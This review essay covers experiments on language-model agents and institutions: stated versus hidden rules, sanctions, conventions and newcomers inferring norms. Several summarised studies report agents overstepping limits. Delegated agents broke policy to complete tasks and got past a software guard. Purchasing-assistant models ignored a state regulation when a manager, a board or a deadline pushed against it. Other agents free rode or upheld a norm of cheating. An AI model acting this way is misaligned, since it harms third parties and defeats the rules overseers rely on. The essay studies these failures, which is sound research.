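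The Knight essay argues that agents must watch how others punish in order to judge whether an institution is still effective. This applies even to a state with police and courts, because a law has no effect if officers won't arrest, prosecutors won't prosecute and judges won't rule. But a lack of punishment is hard to interpret. If everyone picks apples and nobody criticises anyone, a newcomer can't tell whether the villagers are still ready to enforce Ophilia's rule or have forgotten it. They learn that the rule has lapsed only when somebody breaks it and nobody objects. The attributes that Hadfield and Weingast derived, such as stability and clarity, explain why a group might keep following an institution, but a newcomer still has to check that the group does.

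### A regulation, a manager and a board

Later work has tested language models on written rules with and without a competing instruction. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, agents delegated tasks and could break policy to get them done. Without any institution, violations rose from none to 20.8 per cent as the researchers made the permitted internal route less attractive. Agents whose instructions included a written statement of the rules committed no violations in 384 episodes. A software guard that made only local checks let through 22 in the same number of episodes. A written statement alone can therefore be very effective in some settings.

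In Emergence World, a simulated town described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the agents voted on their own laws, but nothing enforced them. A town run by the model Grok lost all ten of its agents within four days, while one run by Gemini kept all ten, despite conflict and destruction of property towards the end.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) studied conflicts between authorities in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* They had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. A state regulation on purchases over $1,000 favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the regulation required a certified supplier and the prompt included no fine or competing instruction, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

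The researchers then described the regulation in neutral terms and added a manager's permission to use any supplier. Compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A cost-cutting policy from the company's board reduced compliance even more, with five models complying no more than 4 per cent of the time, whatever the fine. The models often followed the authority closest to them, although a manager or a board has no power to suspend a state regulation.

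When the prompt described a small fine and an unlikely audit, Grok complied 8 per cent of the time and Gemini 12 per cent. When it also mentioned that another company had been fined, their compliance rose to 92 and 80 per cent. News of a fine resembles the villagers' criticism in Skymeadow, since it is evidence that somebody still enforces the rule. It also raises the penalty that a purely self-interested buyer would expect, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

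The statement of a rule can also reveal that it is weakly enforced. Gemini always complied when the prompt called the regulation a requirement and mentioned no penalty. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance dropped to 34 per cent. That fine equals the price difference between the cheapest certified and uncertified suppliers, so even a company certain to be caught would only break even by complying.

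Okamoto and colleagues also told the models which authority came first, instructing them to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked. Under nine kinds of pressure from employees, this instruction raised average compliance by 76 percentage points for Grok but only 7 for another model, GLM. It was least reliable when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline. In that case, with a small fine and the neutral description of the regulation, only one of the twelve models complied every time, and three never did.

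## Societies of language models with and without institutions

When language models play every member of a group, nobody has settled the group's norms in advance. The villagers in Skymeadow, by contrast, followed a script, and Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing assistants each made decisions alone. Since 2024, researchers have let models in groups develop conventions, punish one another and write their own laws. A few have compared groups with and without written rules.

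### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups with no institution. Each group had 24 agents running the same model. At each step the program picked two agents at random, and each of the two chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50. An agent saw only its own last five meetings and had no information that it belonged to a group.

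Two agents that choose at random match one time in ten, so each loses 35 points per meeting on average. Once the whole group uses the same letter, each gains 100. Groups running each of the four models agreed on a letter, and with three of the models they did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also agreed, as did groups that chose from the whole alphabet. A posted rule naming the letter to use would have gained each agent about 135 points per meeting at the start and nothing once the group had agreed.

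The agents reached agreement because they repeated what worked. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents kept their letter 99 per cent of the time if their first meeting was a match and switched 97 per cent of the time if they had failed to match. A letter that is slightly more common produces more matches, so more agents keep it.

All the letters are equally good, so each should win equally often, but some won much more than others, partly because individual agents were already biased towards certain letters. With the whole alphabet available, agents overwhelmingly started with A, and their groups always settled on it. But groups also developed a bias when their members started with none. Agents running Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 per cent of first meetings, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third meeting the figure was 56.3 per cent. Much of the difference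 came from agents that had failed twice. Those that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent. Testing these agents individually, before they had any history, would not have revealed the bias.

This sort of bias can determine which option a large enough group adopts. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a follow-up in which Flint and colleagues measured how models choose between pairs of words and then simulated much larger populations. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The bias does no harm when the options are letters, but if one option were better for the group, as red was better than blue in the berry patch, it could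 just as easily favour the worse one.

Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions. They took a group that had agreed on one letter and added agents that always played the other. Experiments with people had suggested that a committed minority of about a quarter could overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker of two letters even without added agents. An agent in this game knows only what its last few partners did, so a posted rule naming one letter would give it a second source of information. Nobody has tested whether that would make a convention harder to overturn.

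The naming game leaves out most of what makes norms difficult, though. No agent gains by departing from the common letter, so the agents don't need to punish each other.

### Sanctions without a stated rule

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose between a group with sanctions and one without, as Gürerk and colleagues had done with people. Seven agents played 15 rounds with the original payoffs, in which each agent earned 40 tokens per round if no one cooperated and 52 if everyone cooperated fully. The prompts explained the payoffs but did not suggest how much anyone should contribute.

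A contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while each penalty token destroys four. The last column below shows how much the agents lost by punishing, calculated from these values and the published averages. A free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer in a round.

| Model | Contribution, out of 20 | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Payoff per round | Lost to punishment |
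|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
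| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The first four are conventional models and the rest are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The conventional models contributed more and never free rode. Llama contributed the most, but GPT-4o earned more while contributing five tokens fewer, because it hardly ever punished. At its highest setting, o3-mini contributed a fair amount but earned less than it would have in a group where nobody did anything.

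People in the original experiment assigned 1.66 penalties for every reward. Every model assigned more rewards than penalties, and the conventional models assigned at most one penalty for every two rewards.

The reasoning models free rode largely because they worked out the standard textbook answer, which is to contribute nothing, since in a group of seven a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the contributor. The worst case, o1-mini, mentioned free riding in its written explanations for 28 per cent of contribution decisions and appealed to cooperation in 28 per cent. The most cooperative models did so in 0.1 per cent and 92 per cent. o1-mini also tended to avoid the group with sanctions, often because it seemed risky or complicated, and then argued that without sanctions it had no reason to contribute. Its average contribution fell to 1.4 tokens when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues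 made cooperation more valuable by raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, although they ran that version only once.

I would not read this as a law about reasoning, and neither do the results require it.

The o3-mini agents at the low and medium settings rarely free rode, but they gave about half their tokens almost regardless of what happened. The researchers could afford only one run each of o1-preview and of o3-mini at its highest setting. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. A model's written explanation may not give the real cause of its choice. Every agent could choose its group, so the experiment has no control condition that isolates the effect of sanctions.

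The option to punish can help a group of agents running one model and harm a group running another. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2025 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve agents repeatedly decided how much to give one another. When the researchers added costly punishment, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while agents running Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources.

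### When punishing becomes the offence

In a group with no stated rule, members also have to decide what deserves a penalty. Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, had seven GPT-4 agents discuss this question. They adapted a game by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who used the word "metanorm" for a norm about how to treat people who fail to punish violations. Each agent either took a test, worth about 50 points, or cheated and got about 30 more. The agents then saw everyone's score and who had cheated, and discussed the results in turn. A speaker could give up 20 points to take 90 from another agent, so cheating raised an agent's expected score only if the chance of punishment was below one in three.

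The prompt also gave each agent a level of boldness and of vengefulness. With both set high, ten runs had very different outcomes. In two, nobody punished anyone. In two others, an honest agent punished a cheater and a second cheater retaliated. In two more, almost everybody cheated, and the other agents punished those who punished cheating, because they judged that punishing people for something everyone did was disrupting order.

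Horiguchi and colleagues present their results as the emergence of a metanorm against those who let cheaters off. In these two runs, however, the groups enforced their members' freedom to cheat, which Boyd and Richerson's result allows for. GPT-4's training data certainly included the view that cheating in tests is wrong, but these groups still settled on the opposite norm.

It is harder to say whether the cheating groups were worse off, because the payoffs that Horiguchi and colleagues list include no loss to anyone else when an agent cheats. A group that always cheats and never punishes would average 80 points per agent, compared with 50 for an honest group. Each punishment lowers the group's total by 110 points, no matter who is punished. The agents who defended honesty therefore lowered welfare as it is usually measured, because the game leaves out whatever harm makes cheating wrong.

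### Rules from a vote and rules from outside

*Internal vs. External*, whose agents never voted to punish one another at their own expense, also measured how written rules affected a group's wealth. Groups of six agents played a public goods game for 40 rounds, and each agent received 10 tokens per round. After every tenth round, an overseer removed the poorest agent. Some groups had no rules, and others could propose rules and vote on them every ten rounds. A third set received rules from an automated search, a method from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026). The search repeatedly rewrote a list of rules and kept the versions that scored best in trial games. It produced three rules: contribute all 10 tokens, spend one token to punish anyone who contributed less, and announce that you will contribute 10.

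The table shows average wealth as a share of what an agent would earn over 40 rounds if everyone contributed everything. The overseer removes agents along the way, so even a group that always contributes everything can reach only 0.75.

| Each token in the pool becomes | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 tokens | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 1 token | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
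| 0.75 tokens | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

In the ordinary game (first row), the imposed rules brought groups almost to the maximum. The rules that agents wrote themselves also helped, but less. In the last row, contributing destroys wealth, so a group does best if everyone keeps everything. The researchers left the imposed rules unchanged, the agents kept contributing, and these groups became the poorest of the three. The voting groups, which could take the new payoffs into account, were the richest.

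In the middle row, contributing neither adds nor removes wealth, so all three kinds of group should have reached 0.75. Groups without rules fell about an eighth short, presumably because their members punished one another. The paper states that nobody spent anything on punishment in these runs, but the overall scores it reports for these groups are too low for that to be true. If punishment is the explanation, rules prevented some waste even where they could not make the group more productive.

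Groups with the imposed rules came so close to the maximum that they must have lost little or nothing to punishment. Their agents may have contributed because the prompt told them to, or because they expected the others to punish them under the second rule if they didn't. In the ordinary game, an agent that kept its 10 tokens would gain 7.5 but could lose 15 if all five others punished it. Running the game again without the punishment rule would help distinguish these two explanations. The comparison also favoured the imposed rules, because the researchers chose the best set using the same ten starting conditions they later used to compare the groups.

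The paper also reports results from two other settings. In the first, teams gathered materials for building projects. Groups with imposed rules completed 92 per cent of the work, compared with 70 per cent for voting groups and 62 per cent for groups without rules. Voting groups and groups without rules did not differ significantly on the paper's overall score. In the second setting, agents bartered goods and knew only their own needs, and neither kind of rule made a significant difference.

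### Laws for a shrinking lake

Rehm (2026) went further in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* and let agents write laws that the program enforced. Five agents shared a lake for up to twelve rounds. Each needed seven fish a round and left the game for good if its catch and savings fell short. The remaining fish doubled after each harvest, up to the lake's capacity. Language models have often done badly at this kind of task. *Guardrails Between Agents* mentions an earlier study of shared resources in which 43 of 45 combinations of model and scenario ended in collapse.

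All of Rehm's agents could talk to one another. In half the main runs they could also write laws as short computer programs, see a preview of what each would do, and vote. Laws that passed could limit catches, fine members, move fish between accounts or expel somebody. Rehm used eight models and ran each condition 40 times:

| Lake's capacity | No one starved, without laws | No one starved, with laws |
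|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100, more than enough | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65, just enough overall | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56, too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is significant on its own (*p* = 0.035) but not after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (*p* = 0.21). Under scarcity, laws made no significant difference.

A run counts as a success here even if the group expelled some of its members, as long as nobody starved. Rehm found that, in the harshest setting, letting the models reason at length raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and so did giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start. Although the success rates were equal, all eleven groups that succeeded with longer reasoning did so by expelling members, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members.

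Agents often proposed laws that would expel someone and then voted them down. The outcome depended heavily on what the preview showed. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and put versions of it to a vote. When the preview named an agent who would have to leave at once, 8 per cent voted for it. When the removal would happen only in a later crisis, and the preview therefore showed nobody leaving, 55 per cent did. Giving voters the full text of the law did not close the gap, although most of them could describe the removal in their own words. Publishing a rule is apparently not enough to make voters weigh its consequences.

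### The same limit, hidden or shown

Neither of these studies isolates the effect of displaying a rule, because groups with rules also had different instructions or enforcement. The computing-capacity experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* comes closer, because the same cap of 30 units applied whether or not agents could see it.

When agents running on one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, were instructed to maximise total welfare, the group's efficiency was 83 per cent with no cap, 96 per cent with a hidden cap and 90 per cent with a visible one. Some agents had treated the visible cap as a target. Adding a short instruction to regard 30 as a ceiling and ask only for what the task needed raised efficiency to 93 per cent, recovering about half the loss from showing the cap. Across all four models, the instruction reduced requests for exactly 30 from agents that needed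 less from 16 in 256 to none.

The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and for only one model, so it needs repeating. The software also enforced the cap by itself, so agents didn't have to punish anyone or agree on whom to punish, which is where a visible rule is supposed to help most. Still, agents who were given only a number clearly had to guess what the rule was for, and some guessed wrong.

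### What the models have already read

The argument for a visible rule concerns agents that do not know what their group approves of. Language models, however, are trained on text about public goods games, overfishing and cheating, and about how people react to all three. Anagnou and Salge point out that a model will probably recognise a prompt that begins by announcing a public goods game. The experimenter also tells it the payoffs, and often what to maximise. In their view, such experiments show that models can sustain norms when given a reason to, but not which norms they would form on their own.

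Training can distort, in either direction, a comparison between groups with and without a written rule. Agents without the rule may have already learned that contributing is decent, which makes the rule look less useful than it would be to agents that hadn't learned this. But developers also train these models to follow instructions, so a rule in the prompt may change behaviour even if no agent expects the others to enforce it. The groups that kept contributing when contributions destroyed wealth may be an example.

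Anagnou and Salge propose testing for the second problem by removing whatever lets agents reward or punish one another and seeing whether the behaviour persists. If it does, the group is not currently maintaining it, and it may come from training or the prompt. They also recommend running the same group many times, because a norm should be able to turn out differently in different runs, as the choice of letter did in Ashery and colleagues' small groups. If every run ends the same way, something other than the group's history is determining the result.

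Rewording the game is a weaker precaution, because a model can still recognise the rules and the arithmetic. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described their game as a community project, with investments instead of contributions. Llama behaved as before, but free riding by o1-mini fell from 69 to 46 per cent in a single run, so the wording evidently had some influence.

Arbitrary rules help more, because a model can't learn from its training text whether its group uses Q or M. The invented rules in *Reading the Room* and *NormGym* have the same advantage. Researchers still have to check whether models favour certain options, such as the letter A, and vary which option the group approves of. *Internal vs. External* changed the payoffs so that the familiar answer became the wrong one, which shows whether agents are responding to their situation or repeating what they have already learned. Anagnou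 and Salge also suggest comparing a model before and after the training that makes it helpful and obedient, which would help to separate what it learned from text from its habit of following instructions.

None of these population experiments combines an arbitrary rule, members who enforce it at a loss to themselves, and a comparison between groups that can and cannot read the rule. Anyone who runs such an experiment should measure what agents do rather than what they promise, because a language model may apologise for a violation, promise to improve and then carry on as before.

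## Language-model newcomers facing a rule nobody states

Two 2026 studies supply part of what the population experiments lack. In both, a language model joins a group that already enforces an arbitrary rule. *NormGym*, by Binze Li, Gillian Hadfield and three co-authors, also includes a version in which the model can read the rule. In *Reading the Room*, the model must work out the rule or lose access to the group's advice.

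### A café where everyone leaves by the left door

NormGym is a grid world with ten layouts, among them a café, a library and a post office. Each of six to ten agents has an errand in two parts, such as reaching a seat and then leaving. Their shirts are orange, green or blue, which marks three social groups. A language model controls the newcomer, and path-planning programs control everyone else. The world has one norm at a time, from a list of 50 silly rules in four families:

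| Family | Number of norms | What the norms restrict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where agents may go | Leave only by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | How and when they move | Move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | How they queue | Queue in a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Who gets which door, seat or space | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right |

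The environment lets agents break the rule, but a violator loses 20 points and carries a red cross that everybody can see for one step. Each half of the errand earns 10 points, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole errand. Agents also lose 5 points for a collision and 0.1 for each step. The environment imposes these penalties, so no agent gives anything up to punish another.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model that the group follows a norm and ask it to infer what the norm is. At every step, the model writes down its best guess and its confidence in that guess. One of the neighbours ignores the norm, so the model can observe violations. The researchers then freeze the last guess and test the model six times, three in the café with new starting positions and three in a layout it has never seen. They arranged the doors and goals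 so that the shortest route always breaks the norm.

The main measure is joint success, the share of tests in which the newcomer completes both halves of its errand without breaking a norm. A newcomer that just stands still therefore doesn't count as a success, even though it breaks no norms.

| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
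| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Best human performance | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Opus 5, the best model, reached 95.7 per cent of its goals in the café, so it failed mostly by breaking the norm while pursuing them.

The human figure reflects only the best performance on each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 selected norms, so about four people tried each one. If every person had an even chance of mastering a norm, at least one of four would master it 94 per cent of the time. The figure shows that people can learn these norms in the time available, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but a typical person may do much worse.

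### What the model gained from being told

GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model that the researchers also tested after telling it the norm, with the same errands and penalties. In the 150 café tests, it succeeded 66 times when it had to guess the norm and 136 times when it knew the norm, a reduction of five sixths in its failures.

A one-line description of the rule helped most with queues, where successes rose from 10 to 44 out of 48. For the access norms, they rose from 25 to 36 out of 36. A newcomer can learn which door to use from a few departures, but to learn a zigzag queue it has to track several agents' positions over many steps, which is presumably why the description helped so much more with queues.

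Even when the model knew the norm, 14 failures remained in the café. Ten of them involved procedure or allocation norms, which can require an agent to count its own moves or notice who already occupies an area.

This is the cleanest comparison so far between a stated and a hidden rule for a language model, but it tested only one model, and the statement was always true. The gain would probably differ for other models. Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 per cent of its café tests without help, so it could have gained at most 44.7 points, less than the 46.7 that GPT-5.6 Sol gained.

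The researchers also trained reinforcement-learning agents from scratch, each for a million steps under one norm. In the café, the simpler of their two networks reached every goal when there were no penalties for violations or collisions. With both penalties, it reached 10.7 per cent of them. It waited on more than half of its steps, and in about a fifth of the tests it only waited. These agents could not tell what the group forbade, and waiting was a fairly safe way to avoid punishment. A hidden rule can therefore reduce the useful work a newcomer does, as well as expose it to penalties.

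### 173 moves that nobody punished

The stronger language models improved their guesses about the norm during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although they kept breaking the norm and being penalised for it. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or equally on others' experience and their own.

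In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves in front of it, and none received a red cross. The model revised its guess only at step 96, after one of its own moves brought a penalty.

One of those moves should have been enough to discard the guess, because the environment penalised every violation immediately. Even if the model had assumed that the group punished only one violation in ten, the chance of 173 violations in a row going unpunished would be about one in 80 million. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner handled such evidence well because its designers had built in the rule for updating beliefs.

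Part of the difference between a model's own violations and other agents' may come from how the researchers set up its memory. The prompt included text noting when the newcomer had a red cross, and up to five of its older violations stayed in memory. Other agents' crosses appeared only in the current picture and were lost after that step unless the model had mentioned them in its reasoning. This is a poor explanation for the 173 moves, though, because the memory also listed everyone's positions over the last ten steps, which at that rate would have covered about thirty of the moves at any time.

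When newcomers learn only from their own mistakes, a group that keeps admitting them keeps losing points. Suppose ten newcomers arrive one after another, the group approves of one door out of three, and each newcomer tries the doors in random order until it goes unpunished. Each makes one mistake on average, at 20 points per mistake, so together they lose about 200 points. If the later ones learned from watching the first, they would all together lose about 20. A sign on the approved door would prevent nearly all of the loss in either case, so it would save about ten times as many points when newcomers don't learn by watching.

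The models also inferred rules that did not exist. Opus 5 often ended the learning period with four or more rules. The researchers classified these and found that 43 per cent were additions that were neither part of the real norm nor implied by it, while 29 per cent only repeated the instructions. For one queueing norm, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a route to the exit and several areas to keep out of. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner made the same kind of mistake. Such rules may cause no violations, but they can send a newcomer on detours. Stating the norm would remove the need to guess what else might be forbidden.

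### What the neighbours lost

NormGym also measures the newcomer's effect on community welfare, defined as the average total reward of the other agents. When a weaker model played the newcomer, community welfare was lower and the other agents took more steps to reach their goals.

These losses come mostly from the newcomer getting in the way. The norms are silly and neighbours lose no points for punishing, so a violation by itself doesn't lower their scores. They lose 0.1 points for each extra step they take to get around the newcomer and 5 for each collision they cause. Even a newcomer that obeyed the norm perfectly would lower welfare if it blocked the door. The published comparison is between models, so it doesn't show whether telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm made its neighbours better off.

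To test whether training could teach a model to infer norms, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best results came from rewarding it both for choosing permitted moves and for judging whether somebody else's move broke the norm. Its accuracy at judging rose from 53 to 84 per cent, but joint success in the full game rose only from zero to 13.7 per cent, or seven tests out of 51. The trained model still hardly revised its guesses when it watched others. A larger model might respond better to the same training.

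### Shut out of the discussion

In *Reading the Room*, three agents discuss 50 difficult exam questions, with three rounds for each. The newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that does better when it can read the others' reasoning. The other two run on GPT-5 nano and follow one of 48 silly norms, such as including a star emoji, writing "drendal" instead of "and", or using the word "true" exactly twice. If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the other two reply only "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more as the questions go on.

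The simplest newcomer had only a memory of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the norm, and it answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly, well below the score of a newcomer that the others always answered. Replacing the small model with Claude Sonnet did not solve the problem.

The researchers then added a normative module, which edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. Like the module in Skymeadow, it gives a language model separate steps for thinking about what the group expects. They tried four designs:

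- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to match the way the others write, without ever formulating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first writes down the supposed norm in a sentence or two and then applies it.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps notes on what each of the others seems to believe about the norm, and combines them into a revised guess.
- **Contrastive** compares the others' messages with messages of the newcomer's that they refused to answer.

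All four helped, but how much depended heavily on the model running the module. Direct Edit did best on average, with 61 per cent of its messages following the norm. Infer + Edit, which writes the rule down, managed 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B but only 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B, probably because a wrong description spoils every message that follows.

Differences in the prompts complicate the comparison with the memory-only newcomer. That newcomer's instructions never mention a norm. They tell it to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if the others seem unwilling to engage. Three of the modules start from a prompt stating that the group has a hidden convention, and the fourth, Direct Edit, tells the model to match the others' style. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling the model that there is something to look for.

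No version told the newcomer the norm, so the study can't show whether a newcomer that broke a norm had failed to discover it or failed to carry it out. Some of the norms are hard to carry out, since a model that knows it must use "true" exactly twice can still lose count. The modules followed norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, 61 per cent of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17 per cent of the time.

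### Copying the wrong habits

In a second experiment, individual members of the group also had habits that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might be to include a lightning bolt, while one agent liked stars and another kept using the invented word "velmish". A newcomer could tell the norm from the habits without experimenting, because both agents use the lightning bolt and an agent that leaves out the star still gets answers.

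The modules seldom made this distinction. Those that followed the norm better also copied more of the habits. One Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt but then wrote that every response must also include stars, "side" and "velmish". The Theory of Mind and Contrastive modules, which are supposed to look at what the group punishes, copied the habits somewhat less than the others did.

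Many modules copied habits more often than they followed the norm, but the measure exaggerates this because it counts every message that contains at least one of the habits. A module that copies each of three habits half the time, independently, will copy at least one in 87.5 per cent of its messages.

People also copy pointless behaviour, which psychologists call over-imitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* gives some of its history. Researchers first saw it in three- and four-year-olds, who watched somebody get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box and then copied even the steps that plainly did nothing. Later studies found it in adults and in different cultures. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip the useless steps.

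Over-imitation may be sensible for a newcomer who doesn't know which actions matter. Adding a star to a message has almost no downside, but leaving out something the group requires means losing its help. The researchers note that children do much of this copying because they take the odd actions to be norms, and that they copy less when copying has a significant downside, so the researchers gave it one for the models.

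The newcomer's messages could be at most 200 words long, and the other agents were given long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or laying out twelve numbered steps. A fourteen-line sonnet at eight words a line uses more than half the limit. The newcomer and its module were both told about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply with nearly every module and model, whereas a selective imitator would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best, both fell by more than half.

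The researchers conclude that the models imitate without working out what the group enforces. They infer from the drop in performance that copying continued under the limit, so the evidence for this is indirect. The new habits were also far more conspicuous than a star or an odd word, so they may have made the real norm harder to spot.

*NormGym* reports a more favourable result for a stronger model. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered and gave all its neighbours an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every step. The model still succeeded every time on six norms, but did worse on the two that forbade a particular door. Because the model had already mastered all eight, the test provides little evidence about norms that are difficult for the model.

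### Being told that there is a norm

Besides hiding a rule or stating it, one can tell newcomers only that some rule exists. Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, tested this with 38 group chats whose members follow a local norm, such as answering bad news with a practical question instead of sympathy. A language model reads the conversation and writes one reply, and nobody punishes it if the reply breaks the norm.

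With ordinary instructions, eight models followed the norm in 33.2 per cent of the chats on average. When the prompt added that the group might have a repeated pattern or norm, the average rose to 46.1 per cent. Most of the increase came from Claude Fable 5, which rose from 47.4 to 81.6 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rose from 36.8 to 84.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 barely changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. Gemini's results need some caution because another Gemini model helped select the chats and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the replies.

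Fable 5 and Gemini could evidently infer these norms from the conversation, but often did so only when the prompt suggested it. Such a hint is not always enough, since the models in NormGym had one from the start and Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded in fewer than a quarter of its tests there. A chat transcript may be easier to learn from than the movements of ten agents on a map.

Stating a familiar norm can work as a reminder. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three models ordinary errands in 550 simulated scenes, such as crossing a road that has a crosswalk. When norms were not mentioned, the models reached their goals 67.4 per cent of the time but followed the relevant norm only 24.7 per cent of the time. Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, improved compliance, and stating the specific rule improved it further. The models have surely read about crosswalks, so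 the statement mainly reminded them of a norm they already knew, whereas in NormGym it had to supply the knowledge.

Some evidence also suggests that strong models learn from others' behaviour. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) ran 1,000 short group chats with each of six models. The other members followed a hidden norm and showed disapproval when the model broke it. The more often others followed the norm before Claude Opus 4.7 first broke it, the less the model broke it afterwards (a rank correlation of −0.33). The correlation was −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and close to zero for the four open models.

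Both correlations are modest and have another possible explanation. If a norm is easy for a model to follow, the model will first break it late, after seeing many examples, and will seldom break it again. That would produce a negative correlation even if the model learned nothing from the examples. Ruling this out would require an experiment that varies the number of examples for the same norm.

How the group showed its disapproval also mattered. Across the six models, a direct complaint led the model to apologise or change course 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 61.4 per cent for a mocking imitation. A sanction that identifies what was wrong partly states the rule.

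### When every member is a newcomer

Stating the rule is useful in NormGym because the neighbours already obey it and the environment punishes violations. A newcomer that reads "leave by the left door" therefore learns a fact about the group. In a café full of newcomers with no automatic penalties, there would be no norm yet for those words to describe, and they could help only if the agents expected one another to act on them. Neither study tests this case. *Reading the Room* acknowledges as a limitation that its single newcomer joins a group with a stable order.

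Researchers could test this by adapting NormGym to let language models control everyone in the café, penalize them for each red cross they hand out, and announce a door to only some groups.

Research on whole teams gives some reason for caution. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put five copies of the same model into worlds whose workings the copies had to discover. In one world, an apple's colour and ripeness determined what it was worth and how quickly another would grow. The study shows what happens when several newcomers learn at once, but it is not about norms, because these are facts about the environment that nobody enforces. The agents could not talk to one another, though each kept notes across five attempts at the same world.

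Discovering how the world worked often raised the agents' earnings but did not reliably make them cooperate. In a world with a polluted river, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning over time. In the orchard, every team eventually ate the last apple, including teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which are newer than the models in NormGym. The strongest model's notes described the conflict between eating now and leaving enough to regrow.

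Guo and colleagues also mixed five models in one team. A single cooperative agent could keep the river clean for everyone, at a loss to itself, but it could not save the orchard, because the others could eat any apples it left.
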